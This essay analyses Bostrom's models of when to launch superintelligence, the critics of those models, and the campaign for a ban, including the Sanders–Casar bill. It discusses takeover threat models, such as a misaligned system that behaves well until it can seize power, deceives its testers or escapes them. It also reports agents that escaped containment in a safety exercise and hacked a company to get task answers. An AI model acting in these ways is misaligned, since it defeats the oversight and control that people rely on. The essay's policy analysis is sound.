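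This doesn't make a 97% risk acceptable. Bostrom told a critic that it would be highly misleading to say it does, because the calculation shows only that launching would raise life expectancy. At that risk, people have a 3% chance of living for 1,400 years and a 97% chance of dying immediately. That averages out at 42 years, but many people would sensibly prefer the ordinary 40.

The figure also depends on the benefit being huge and reaching everyone. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the break-even risk would be 33%. If only one person in ten received the life-extending treatment and everyone else lived for the usual 40 years, average life expectancy would be 176 years and the break-even risk would be 77%, but nine people in ten would be taking that risk without gaining anything. The break-even risk also falls if some outcomes are worse than death. If a tenth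 of catastrophes were as bad as success would be good, perhaps because people lived on in permanent servitude, it would be 88%.

In this model, x is the chance that AI kills everyone, which may be lower than the chance that it is misaligned. Bostrom thinks it is far from certain that a misaligned superintelligence would kill every human. On his assumptions, someone with almost no confidence in alignment could therefore still favour a launch. That seems too generous, because survivors who had lost control of their future might never get the 1,400 healthy years that made the gamble attractive.

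### When waiting pays

People can build superintelligence now, never build it, or wait while researchers make it safer. If they wait, some of them will die in the meantime.

A simplified version of the model shows how to compare the two. Let p be the risk of catastrophe at launch. To benefit from superintelligence, a person has to live until the launch and then survive it, and the chance of surviving it is 1 − p. Waiting a year lowers the chance of living until the launch by the yearly death rate. It raises the chance of surviving the launch, in proportion, by the yearly fall in p divided by 1 − p. So waiting pays while

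(yearly fall in p) ÷ (1 − p) > yearly death rate

Suppose that 1% of people die each year. If the risk is 20% and falling by 5 percentage points a year, the left-hand side is 0.05 ÷ 0.8, or about 6%, so people should wait. If the risk is 5% and falling by half a point a year, the left-hand side is about 0.5%, so they should launch.

The speed of safety progress therefore matters as well as the level of risk. If the 20% risk were falling by only half a percentage point a year, waiting would no longer be worthwhile, even though launching would be four times as dangerous as it is at 5%. If nobody were making any progress, the rule would imply launching immediately at any risk below break-even. This is uncomfortable, because a civilisation that had given up on safety research would have more reason to hurry than one that was working hard on it. But the rule treats the speed of progress as fixed,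 and the best response to slow progress may be to put far more people to work on safety.

This rule leaves out the years that people enjoy while they wait and the few deaths that follow a successful launch. Bostrom includes both in his full model, where safety work removes a constant share of the remaining risk each year. If the risk starts at 50%, the best plan is to launch at once when that share is 1%, wait 9.4 years when it is 10%, and wait 3.9 years when it is 50%. Waiting gains too little when progress is slow, and a short wait is enough when progress is fast because most of the risk reduction comes early.

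Bostrom's model overstates how many people would die during a short delay. He uses a constant death rate of 2.5% a year because it gives people an average of 40 more years to live, but real deaths are concentrated in old age. His own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to 62 million a year, or about 0.8% of the world's population. The death rate among people alive now will rise as they get older, but for a delay of up to a decade, 1% is much more accurate than 2.5%.

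The difference is large. If safety work removes a share r of the remaining risk each year and the death rate is d, the simplified rule favours launching once the risk has fallen to

p = d ÷ (d + r)

With r at 10%, that means launching once the risk falls to 20% if the death rate is 2.5%, as Bostrom assumes, but only once it falls to 9% if the death rate is 1%. His full formula gives a similar result: if the risk starts at 20%, the best wait is eight months at the 2.5% death rate and more than eight and a half years at 1%.

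### Discounting, quality of life and diminishing returns

Few people care as much about being alive in the year 3000 as about being alive next year. Bostrom allows for this with a discount rate, which makes later years count for less. At 3% a year, a year of life a century from now counts for about 5% of a year now. The 1,400 years then count as 33 and the 40 years as 18, so the break-even risk drops from 97% to 44% without any change in beliefs about AI.

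He then supposes that life after a successful launch is twice as good as life today, and that extra years are worth less to people who already expect to live a long time. The table adds these assumptions one at a time, so each row includes those above it. The break-even figures compare launching now with never launching, and all but the first were calculated for this report from his formulas. The delays assume that the risk falls by a tenth each year.

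| Assumptions | Break-even risk | Best delay from a 20% risk | Best delay from a 50% risk | Best delay from an 80% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longer life only | 97% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 3% discount rate | 44% | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
| Life twice as good | 72% | None | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
| Diminishing returns | 61% | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |

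Making the future more attractive shortens the delay, but only up to a point. Even if the future were infinitely good, people with a 3% discount rate should launch at once only if the risk were below about 34%. Above that, they should wait, because a year of safety work adds more to the expected value of launching than a year of deaths and discounting takes away. So once readers of a positive vision believe that the future could be very good, making it sound ten times better gives them hardly any more reason to hurry, since they need a better chance of reaching it.

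Bostrom's model makes only a mild allowance for diminishing returns to extra years of life. He points out that few people would accept a coin flip in which heads doubles their remaining lifespan and tails kills them. A person whose returns diminish at his middle setting, which he takes from health economics, would also refuse. But leaving discounting aside, that person would accept if heads multiplied their remaining life by about 2.6. With 40 years left, they would flip a coin between immediate death and 102 more years, a bet many real people would surely refuse.

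Under the assumptions in the last row, people who delay for the best length of time still launch when the chance of killing everyone is about 18% to 21%, depending on the initial risk. If the risk halves every year instead, they launch when it is about 4%.

Bostrom also considers giving priority to people who are worse off. This favours an earlier launch, because people who are old, sick or poor have less to lose and may not live to see a later one. What he calls the "full cup" view, on which living far beyond 70 adds little to a person's life, favours a later launch. The young would then have much to lose from a failed launch, and the old would gain little from a successful one. He rejects this view because old age is now so often a time of illness, which he expects superintelligence to cure. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, more than two-thirds of whom would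 give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health.

### "Swift to harbor, slow to berth"

In his more detailed models, Bostrom divides the wait into the time until somebody can build AGI and a deliberate pause before its makers deploy it widely. He assumes safety research speeds up once researchers can study the real system and use it to help them. In his scenarios, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first few months of the pause and 25% a year for the next year. After that it falls by 5% or 10% a year for five years, and then by 2% a year.

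Suppose that AGI is five years away and that safety work reduces the risk by 5% a year until then. The best pause is about nine months if the risk starts at 20%, and just over two years if it starts at 80%. If decision-makers can also make AGI arrive sooner, the best plan in the model for starting risks of 20% or 50% is to build it immediately ("swift to harbor", in Bostrom's words) and then pause for 1.3 years ("slow to berth").

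This advice depends on the burst of safety progress, which Bostrom assumes and nobody has yet observed. The models also assume that all the risk comes at launch. A system capable enough to speed up alignment research might deceive the people studying it or escape from them, so reaching AGI quickly could itself cause the catastrophe. Competition is another difficulty. Bostrom writes that the leading developer is only a few months ahead, which is less than most of the pauses he recommends for high risks. A longer pause would need an agreement among rivals, and they would have less time to negotiate one if they had hurried to reach AGI.

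Bostrom also models the case where people don't know how dangerous the system is, using tests that a system fails more often the riskier it is. The best plan is then to launch if the results are good enough and otherwise keep working, rather than to set a launch date in advance. In the scenario with AGI five years away, testing lengthens the average pause from 1.3 to 3.2 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 20% to 17%. The improvement is small partly because he assumes infrequent and rather insensitive tests. He stresses that testing helps only if decision-makers are willing and able to act on the results, but he doesn't say who they should be or who should check them.

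Bostrom has many worries about pauses. One that came too early might discredit later ones. Governments might exempt military projects, or careful countries might stop while careless ones continued. If chips and algorithms kept improving during a pause, AI could advance explosively once it ended, and a ban that people had accepted as temporary could become permanent. He prefers a pause in which the leading developer uses up its lead, because such a pause ends automatically when a competitor catches up. But for the same reason, it can't protect anyone for long if the safety work isn't finished.

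### Future generations

The surgery comparison fits individuals, who will all die without new medicine, better than it fits humanity as a whole. New people are born as others die, so humanity could survive for a very long time even if it declined the operation.

Bostrom himself made the best-known argument for this view in *Astronomical Waste* (2003). Humanity could eventually fill a vast region of space with worthwhile lives, he argued, so delaying technology means that a huge number of those lives never begin. But he argued that lowering existential risk matters far more, because the opportunity will last for billions of years. He calculated that, for a utilitarian who counts those lives, cutting the risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years.

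Almost the same equation works for humanity as for an individual. *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (Binder, 2021) treats the danger of waiting as the chance that something else, such as a pandemic or a nuclear war, causes extinction first. Suppose that chance is 0.1% a year and the risk from AI falls by 10% a year. Replacing the death rate in d ÷ (d + r) with 0.1% means launching when the risk from AI is about 1%. The answer was 9% or 20% when the danger of waiting was people's own deaths. The technology and the speed of safety progress are the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from whether the model counts the survival of humanity or of individuals.

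Binder concludes that safety research could make extinction more likely, because governments may care more about their own survival than about humanity's. A government that saw a 1% chance each year of its own destruction would launch superintelligence at a 9% risk of extinction. It would wait if the risk were 15%, but go ahead if researchers published a technique that cut the risk to 5%.

Another way to test the person-affecting view is to change who dies. Bostrom mentions in a footnote that the risk could stand for the expected share of people a launch kills. In the simplest model, then, a 97% chance of killing everyone is no worse than certainly killing 97% of people so that the remaining 3% can live for 1,400 years. A critic argued that almost everyone would find the massacre abhorrent, and that anyone who cares even slightly about the future should think the gamble worse still, since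 the 3% could at least have descendants. Bostrom replied that killing people on purpose may be morally different from letting technology progress, and that the massacre would have very unequal results. These are good reasons to condemn the massacre, but they don't make the gamble more attractive.

### The wish for the world to continue

Many people alive now want their children to have good lives and humanity to carry on, and they can want this without a theory on which possible people count morally. Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, objected in the discussion under *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that the model ignores such preferences. Bostrom answered that concern for children favours a later launch but concern for ageing parents favours an earlier one. He said people's wish for the world not to end belongs in an analysis of existential risk, which he had set aside.

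That answer is unsatisfying. If a living person deeply wants humanity to survive, a person-affecting view can count extinction as a loss to them because it defeats that desire. Leaving out this loss requires the narrower assumption that nothing matters to people except the length and quality of their own lives.

Another participant in the discussion tested how much this matters, using the case where the risk starts at 20% and shrinks by a tenth each year. If people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of future generations, the best delay rises from 8 months to 11 years. Life expectancy falls from 1,120 to 1,008 years, while the risk of extinction at launch falls from about 19% to about 6%. So even fairly selfish people might choose a much longer delay, because on Bostrom's assumptions they could make humanity much safer by giving up a small part of a very long life.

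It isn't obvious that people care this much. A defender of the paper pointed to falling birth rates and weak action on climate change, and cited work by Schubert and colleagues, whose participants did not find extinction uniquely bad when asked in the plainest way. This is fair evidence that most people don't put distant generations first. But the test above requires only a modest concern for the future, and people who would hesitate to give up the only 40 years they have left might be more willing to give up years if they expected 1,100.

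### Why an economist gets lower numbers

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, often reaches much lower cut-offs than Bostrom. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), he imagines an AI that makes the economy grow by 10% a year but has a 1% chance of causing extinction in each year of use. People can use it for a while, then stop for good and keep the gains. As they get richer, extra consumption benefits them less and they have more to lose by dying. They should stop when a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption, because the growth then no longer makes up for the risk (10% ÷ 1% = 10).

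Jones assumes that a year of life is initially worth six times a year's consumption. If every doubling of income adds the same amount to people's wellbeing, they should use the AI for 40 years, which raises consumption about 55-fold and carries a total extinction risk of about 33%. If the benefits of income diminish faster, with a risk aversion of 2 (a standard value in economics), they should stop after four and a half years, with consumption up by 57% and a total risk of about 4%.

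At that second setting, wellbeing has a ceiling, and people at today's income are already six-sevenths of the way to it, so even unlimited wealth would justify a one-off risk of at most one in seven, or 14%. That ceiling doesn't limit the value of extra years of life. In Bostrom's simplest model, doubling people's remaining years would justify a risk of up to 50%. Bostrom notes that when Jones also lets AI reduce death rates, the tolerable risk rises greatly.

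So the high cut-offs come mostly from medicine, and wealth contributes much less. A company that mainly promised prosperity could not use Bostrom's 97% to defend its plans. One that promised much longer lives could come closer, but it would have to show that superintelligence would deliver them and that people couldn't get them more safely.

### Who gets to decide

A heart patient chooses to have an operation and bears the risk, whereas launching a superintelligence would impose the risk on everyone, including people who had refused it. Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who has written about AI risk for years, makes consent central to his reply to Bostrom, *Full speed ahead!* He accepts that requiring everyone's consent would amount to a complete ban, but he thinks developers should at least have the consent of a solid majority of the world's population. He is shocked that Bostrom doesn't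 discuss the question.

Consent matters especially because people's interests differ so much. Suppose superintelligence would give everyone another 100 years. Someone with 8 years left would break even at a 92% risk, while a child who could expect another 75 years would break even at 25%. At a 50% risk, the older person gains on average and the child loses, and no single launch date can suit both. Averaging over the whole population hides this conflict, and young children can't vote on it.

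Häggström also doubts that the model describes what people want. He expects that most ordinary people, asked what risk of an AI apocalypse they would accept to live to 1,000, wouldn't accept even 1% and would think the question mad. A defender of the model could reply that they haven't thought it through. Häggström regards that reply as paternalism, and he doesn't favour paternalism that offers people longer lives at a 95% risk of killing them all. The version of the model that counts only longer life does favour an immediate launch at that risk if no safety progress is possible.

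Finally, he argues that the person-affecting assumption lets Bostrom disclaim responsibility for reckless conclusions as mere results of a calculation, while politicians and AI executives may take them as advice. He has a similar worry about a recent essay by Anthropic's Dario Amodei.

Bostrom doesn't appear to have answered Häggström directly, but he responded to similar criticism under *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He wrote that he would not endorse the person-affecting view all things considered, but that it might be one part of a more complex morality. He thinks philosophers can make progress by working out what each part implies on its own. On consent, he said a patient presumably makes the final decision but can still benefit from an analysis of the options. He also conceded that people might quote the paper carelessly.

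These are reasonable defences of doing the research, but weaker defences of how he presents it. Bostrom states that the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy, but his conclusion also calls surgery "the appropriate analogy" without adding that this holds only from one moral view. He expects the matter to be settled by processes that are neither morally ideal nor fully legitimate. If he is right, it is even more important that readers can see that the argument is incomplete.

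### What delay costs people alive today

None of these objections eliminates the harm of delay. If superintelligence would end most disease and ageing, a ten-year delay at today's death rate would deprive more than 600 million people of their chance of a much longer life. New treatments would take time to reach everyone, but that doesn't reduce the number, because a later launch would delay the whole rollout.

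Some supporters of delay reply that failing to provide a benefit is not the same as doing harm. Poisoning people is morally different from failing to invent an antidote. But a ban goes further, because governments would be forcibly stopping people who were trying to invent one. Someone dying of cancer could fairly ask why the state had blocked a cure, and it would not be enough to answer that the cure was only a benefit.

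A better answer is that superintelligence could kill everyone, whereas a risky medical treatment endangers only the patient. On a simple count of deaths, each percentage point of extinction risk amounts to about 82 million expected deaths among people alive today, while a year of waiting means about 62 million. A year's delay therefore saves more of these people than it loses if it lowers the risk by more than about three-quarters of a percentage point. That reduction is easy to achieve if alignment research is going well and impossible if it has stalled.

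There may also be other ways to save those lives. Bostrom agrees that effective anti-ageing medicine, developed without AGI or with more specialised AI, would make longer delays worthwhile. If people became confident that age-related decline would slow by 90% within five years, he thinks it might make sense to wait 50 years before launching. But he doesn't estimate how likely such a breakthrough is. Critics say that he therefore offers a false choice between superintelligence and stagnation. *Keep the Future Human* develops this objection into its own vision.

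Both sides need an estimate of how much another year of work would reduce the risk, and the surveys of researchers and forecasters didn't collect one. Two people who both put the risk at 20% can reasonably disagree about waiting if one expects alignment research to halve it within a few years and the other expects no progress. Anyone who asks dying people to wait should therefore be able to say how researchers will use the time.

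## If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies and the campaign for a ban

In Bostrom's models, waiting is better while safety research is reducing the risk quickly enough. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think that researchers are nowhere near making superintelligence safe and that governments should stop companies from building it. Their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is the best-known case for a ban. Yudkowsky helped found the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2000, when he hoped to build a superintelligence himself. Soares is now its president.

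*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* makes a narrower claim than its title suggests. It predicts that everyone will die if anyone builds superintelligence with methods and knowledge remotely like today's, but it leaves open whether people with much better methods could build it safely.

### The argument in three steps

The argument starts from how companies make AI, which is closer to growing it than to designing it. Engineers choose the structure of a neural network and a way of scoring its output. A training program then repeatedly adjusts billions of numbers in the network to raise the score. Nobody writes goals into those numbers or can yet reliably tell from them what goals the system has. Many different goals can produce the same high-scoring behaviour, so a system that behaves well in training may have goals its makers never intended.

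Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to human evolution. Our ancestors evolved a taste for sweet food because the energy in sugar helped them survive and have children. Their descendants invented artificial sweeteners, which taste sweet but provide almost no energy. While people had only fruit and honey, an observer could not have told whether they wanted the sweetness or the energy, because the two came together. An AI system could likewise please its trainers for years and then pursue something else once it had more options.

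The next step in the argument is that a superintelligence with the wrong goals would win against humanity. It wouldn't need to hate anyone, because almost any goal is easier to achieve with more energy and computers, and without humans who might switch the system off or build a rival. It would also be much better than people at strategy, persuasion and invention. Malo Bourgon, MIRI's chief executive, discussed this with Greenberg in the podcast episode *Could an international agreement protect us from dangerous AI?* (2026). He imagined people who had never seen a gun watching a European ship arrive. They might reasonably expect to win because they guessed that the ship couldn't hold many men.

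Finally, there would be no second try. Engineers usually learn from failures, but they can test their methods only on AI systems too weak to take over. The first system strong enough to take over would be in a situation no earlier system had faced, and if the methods failed then, nobody would be left to correct them. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to launching a space probe, which engineers can't bring back for repairs.

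The argument depends most on this last step. Software often has faults, and people survive them because they can fix them. If people could switch off a superintelligence with slightly wrong goals and retrain it, those goals would be an ordinary, if expensive, engineering problem.

Critics of the book therefore tend to argue that there will be many tries. MacAskill, for example, has pointed out that developers, unlike evolution, can watch a system in a wide range of situations chosen to expose bad behaviour, look for warning signs inside it, and correct it as they go. If AI improves gradually, each generation can also help test the next, and the first system able to take over will be only slightly more capable than one that people have already studied.

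Yudkowsky and Soares can reply that a small increase in ability may change behaviour a lot. A system that would seize power only when it expected to succeed has good reason to cooperate until then, so a long record of good behaviour is weak evidence that it is safe. The AI systems that help with testing might have the same fault.

The critics' answer is fairly persuasive if AI improves slowly enough around that point for people to study each generation for years, but much weaker if they have only weeks. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* describes preliminary evidence that automated research could compress years of progress into months or less. This doesn't show that failure is nearly certain, and the book's case for near-certainty is less convincing than its case that the danger is serious.

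### How sure a campaigner has to be

A reader can support a ban without accepting the whole argument. Someone who gives each of the three steps a 70% chance of being right, assuming the earlier ones are, gets a 34% chance of catastrophe. At 50% for each step, the chance is 12.5%. Bourgon told Greenberg that his estimate might be 75% on some days and 25% on others. He considers any risk approaching 10% unacceptable when all of civilisation is at stake, just as he would worry about boarding a plane with a 25% chance of crashing.

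Yudkowsky and Soares write in *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a page on the book's website, that even a 5% chance of killing everyone is far more than enough to justify shutting down the entire field of AI immediately. In Bostrom's model, by contrast, people who delay superintelligence for the best length of time may still launch it when the risk is around 20%. So the two sides could agree exactly about alignment and still disagree about a ban, partly because Bostrom's model leaves out future generations.

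Yudkowsky and Soares also object to giving a single probability of doom, because it doesn't distinguish between a disaster that people can't prevent and one that they could prevent but won't. Suppose the risk is 80% if companies keep racing and 10% if governments stop them, and there is a 50% chance that governments will. The overall risk is 45%. Someone who hears only that figure may conclude that the outcome is a matter of chance, even though government action would cut the risk by 70 percentage points.

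### "Not yet" and "never"

Some supporters of a ban see great promise in superintelligence, though people often call them "doomers". Bourgon told Greenberg that building a superintelligence people could steer would be the "single greatest thing that humanity could do for our future flourishing". He wants that future but thinks the present race is unlikely to lead to it. Yudkowsky and Soares also hope humanity will get there eventually. They suggest first using biotechnology to enhance human intelligence, so that much more capable researchers can work on alignment.

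Bourgon's condition is a "radically better understanding" of how to build such a system safely, and he doesn't think that would be enough. People would also have to know which values to give it, check that it had acquired them, and stop others from building a dangerous one. They would then have to decide who should direct it. His positive vision has little detail but strict conditions, so it is consistent with campaigning for a ban.

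The best-known version of this position is the Statement on Superintelligence, published in October 2025 by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from powerful technologies. Mindplex's *The misguided crusade against superintelligence* (2025), an essay by an opponent, reports that more than 30,000 people signed the statement within days, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. The organisers also invited the heads of the leading American AI companies to sign, but none did.

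The signatories call for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, "not lifted before" there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in". Under this wording, both conditions are necessary for lifting the ban but not necessarily sufficient, so someone who never wants superintelligence can sign without contradiction, as can someone who hopes to have it in ten years.

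These two people would start to disagree once researchers solved alignment. Some of the concerns behind the Statement, such as extinction, would largely disappear, but others, such as human obsolescence and loss of freedom, might not. A perfectly obedient superintelligence could still leave most people with nothing useful to do, or give its owner enormous power. Someone who objects mainly to those outcomes would have little reason to change their mind.

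### Who would declare a consensus?

The Statement gives no test for "broad scientific consensus", and plausible tests give very different answers. If a two-thirds majority for "probably good" were enough, the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues would have met the condition two years before the Statement appeared. But the respondents' median estimate for extinction or similar disempowerment was 5%, a risk no aviation regulator would call safe. A stricter test might require nine in ten researchers to put the risk below one in a thousand.

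The choice of experts matters just as much. Researchers at AI companies know the systems best, but many would become richer if the ban ended. Safety researchers often chose their field because they were already worried about AI. A panel appointed by governments might balance the two groups, though governments that wanted superintelligence could appoint people likely to approve it.

The word "will" also makes the condition harder to meet than it looks. Experts might agree that a patient team with no competitors *could* build superintelligence safely, but doubt that a company six months ahead of its rival *will*. The consensus would have to cover a particular developer, its plan and the rules it worked under.

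Supporters compare the ban to the rules for medicines, which companies can't sell until independent experts have reviewed the trials. The comparison is helpful because a named regulator examines the evidence and takes responsibility for the decision, without waiting for every scientist to agree. However, a drug company can first test its product on a few hundred volunteers, and if Yudkowsky and Soares are right, nobody can run an equivalent trial of superintelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares would want a theory good enough to predict how a more powerful system would behave, while critics who expect gradual progress might accept a long record of successful tests. The two groups could disagree, on the same evidence, about whether the condition for lifting the ban had been met.

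Public buy-in is also hard to establish. A vote in the United States would not show that people in India or Nigeria accepted the risk. Häggström's standard is the consent of a solid majority of the world's population, and nobody has ever organised a way to obtain that. Without an agreed judge, a conditional prohibition could become permanent because any objector can deny that a consensus exists. It could also end early if the government of the leading developer announces that there is one.

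### From a statement to a bill

Senator Bernie Sanders has gone from quoting the Statement to proposing a stricter ban. In March 2026, his draft bill for a moratorium on new AI data centres cited the Statement's call for a prohibition and both its conditions (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, 2026). On 23 September, he and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which has not become law. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) reports that the bill would prohibit superintelligence permanently and that it faces long odds in a Republican-controlled Congress.

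The bill would pause work on other advanced AI rather than ban it. Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, explains that work on systems trained with at least 10²⁵ computing operations would stop at once. The pause would end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had enough staff and had set clear rules. Companies would then need a charter from the department. But the bill sets no condition under which anyone could build superintelligence, though a later Congress could repeal the ban.

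Sanders's reasons mostly support a conditional ban. He wants to forbid systems "that humanity cannot fully control", and that reason would no longer apply if people learned to control them. Some of his supporters also sound less absolute than the bill. Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer speaking for himself, told the Associated Press that a ban would be good "for the foreseeable future". Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said that superintelligence could go extremely right or extremely wrong, and that "we shouldn't be playing such games".

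The campaign gained urgency from an accident in July 2026. More than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise and hacked the AI company Hugging Face to find answers for their task, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). In *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, the sponsors complain that OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover the breach. They add that OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic have all promised to halt or delay development if it outpaces their safeguards, but none has taken meaningful steps to honour that promise.

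On the day Sanders and Casar introduced their bill, Andrea Miotti, who leads the campaign group ControlAI, published *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*. Miotti (2026) urges governments to act now "instead of waiting for another warning shot". Waiting would be a bad plan because nobody can choose how bad the next accident will be.

The campaign has also reached the British Parliament. More than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support a ban proposed by the MP Alex Sobel, but the government said this was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*).

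### Defining what to forbid

A ban on superintelligence has to define something that doesn't exist yet. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's early summary of their bill, covered systems that "match or exceed" human abilities across a broad range of domains, which would have included AGI. The bill they introduced covers systems that exceed human performance in most domains or tasks, or that are capable of planning and carrying out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. The first test is still far below the usual meaning of superintelligence, and its result may depend on whether a system is compared with an average person or the best expert. The second is closer to what people fear, but no regulator could safely test for it directly.

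The bill therefore also forbids systems with any one of six "superintelligence precursor" traits. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026) quotes the first, which is the capacity "to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. Circumventing restrictions to hack into computers is another. Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) mentions three more:

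- helping people to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons
- deceiving humans
- modifying its own functions

The bill would bar anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with even one of these traits. Reason objects that this would outlaw AI that companies already use, since the bill's own sponsors say today's models can hack into computers and automate AI research. The criminal penalties, which include up to 20 years in prison, would apply to reckless violations as well as deliberate ones.

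This objection is strong. GovAI notes that in August 2026 Anthropic reported AI systems completing 26% of its internal AI research and development work with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier. Whether that counts as "automating" research is debatable, and an engineer should be able to know the answer without risking prison. Deception is an even broader trait, since a chatbot that bluffs in a card game could arguably count as deceptive.

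Supporters of the Statement answer the complaint about vagueness by arguing that campaigners first need to build agreement that some ban is necessary, and that lawyers can work out the wording later. That is a reasonable excuse for vagueness in a petition, but not in a criminal law. A better defence of the precursor list is that a legal limit has to be set below the point of danger. If there is no second try, a law that applies only once superintelligence exists is useless. Regulators can also test whether a model hacks computers much more easily than whether it could defeat humanity. However, such a limit will forbid some systems that would have been harmless.

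A narrower bill could keep much of this benefit. In November Casar suggested a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly designs and builds better AI, and he thought some Republicans might support it. The Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan doubts that superintelligence is near, but he considers this kind of closed loop a more important and more tractable target for regulation than superintelligence itself. He worries that humans would have too few points at which to oversee the process. A rule against removing humans from the process would address the fast progress that makes the "no second try" argument most worrying, and people could support it without agreeing about the risk of extinction.

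### Secret projects and rival states

Even a well-defined ban needs enforcement. MIRI has drafted an international agreement, starting with the United States and China, that would forbid training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of the threshold for the pause in the Sanders and Casar bill. Governments would monitor runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Bourgon thinks they could do this because only a few companies make the advanced chips and the machines that produce them, though he admits it will get harder over time.

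One reason is that algorithms improve. If the computing needed for a given result fell by two-thirds each year, a run of 10²⁴ operations would after two years achieve what takes nearly 10²⁵ today. Governments would have to keep lowering the limit or also restrict research on algorithms. Bourgon's proposal includes stopping certain research. This is more intrusive than counting chips because researchers can share ideas without a data centre.

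The Mindplex essay opposes the whole campaign. It argues that companies ignored a 2023 call for a six-month pause, and that financial and military interests are too strong for a new petition to do better. If the West did stop, it argues, China would gain a monopoly, while North Korea or criminal groups might continue in secret. The author thinks only a good superintelligence can protect against a bad one. He also opposes a ban because he believes humanity has a cosmic duty to create superintelligent "mind children".

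Bourgon agrees that a country or company that stops alone achieves little, so he proposes an agreement between the United States and China that other countries would join, not the one-sided retreat that the essay describes. The objection applies more to the American bill, because its pause would start immediately, while the new department would only have to work with the State Department towards international agreements. According to Roll Call, Casar acknowledged that some people opposed a domestic pause without an international agreement, but answered that no other industry relies on voluntary commitments based on companies' own tolerance for risk. This is a good argument for regulation, but it doesn't explain what would happen if China carried on.

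Relying on a good superintelligence to stop a bad one requires knowing how to build a good one. If nobody knows how, accelerating only brings the first bad one closer. Different views on alignment also explain much of the disagreement over rival states. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025), which Miotti co-wrote, contrasts a "dominance doctrine" with an "extinction doctrine". Both predict rapid progress and immense power. In the dominance doctrine, whoever builds superintelligence controls it and can dominate everyone else, while in the extinction doctrine even the builder loses control. Donald Trump expressed something like the dominance doctrine in September, when he said that "whoever wins superintelligence wins".

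This belief affects whether a government would want to break a treaty. Suppose a government thinks catastrophe would be four times as bad as winning would be good. If it could cheat without being caught, cheating would seem worthwhile whenever it put the risk of catastrophe below 20%. A government that believed Yudkowsky and Soares would see nothing to gain from cheating, but it would want to stop other countries from cheating and might be willing to threaten force.

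Bourgon hopes leaders will change their minds about AI as Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev did about nuclear weapons once they saw the arsenals as a threat to themselves. That could happen, but Reagan and Gorbachev had seen what the weapons did to Hiroshima and Nagasaki. The politics may also be hard. Representative Brad Sherman's office cites the book and consulted Soares on a bill about AI research and threat assessment, but says a pause is unlikely.

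Besides the legal risks, a secret project would have to obtain scarce chips and specialist staff, and it couldn't easily attract customers or investors. A ban could therefore delay superintelligence even if some people broke it, just as laws against counterfeiting are useful although forgers exist. The comparison is imperfect because even one misaligned superintelligence might destroy a country that could survive many forgers.

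### The cures that people would miss

A ban could cause many deaths by delaying new medicine, as Bostrom's timing model shows. Bourgon told Greenberg that this troubles him. He wants to keep today's chatbots, self-driving cars and systems like AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, and he thinks they could provide many of the benefits in the meantime. He concedes that stopping general systems would still sacrifice some benefits, partly because nobody knows exactly where the danger begins, but he thinks racing ahead would probably prevent anyone from getting the cures.

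That reply works only if the line between permitted and forbidden systems is drawn well. Casar also says he is excited about "medical breakthroughs" and that the bill wouldn't pause all AI. But a system that can design vaccines may also be able to help someone design a biological weapon, and that ability is one of the precursor traits. If regulators applied that rule strictly, patients could lose some of the tools that supporters of a ban offer them as a substitute for superintelligence.

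### Whether a prohibition is enough

A campaigner can know that a plan is dangerous without having a better one. An engineer who finds cracks in a bridge should close it even if she doesn't know how to repair it. Likewise, campaigners can honestly tell AI companies to stop because nobody knows how to control what they are building. ControlAI's writers see little sign that the companies are ready. *Nobody Is Prepared for Superintelligent AI* (Bilge, 2026), which Miotti co-wrote, cites a report that OpenAI had dismantled the team that judged whether its systems were too dangerous. OpenAI had said shortly before that it could no longer rule out that one of its systems had "critical" hacking abilities.

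But if nobody knows whether people will learn to align superintelligence, a permanent ban rests on the assumption that they never will, which is as speculative as a company's assurance that they will. A conditional prohibition fits the evidence better. A complete one needs a body that can lift it, a test for that body to apply, and some account of how researchers will use the time. Of these, the Statement supplies only an outline of the test.

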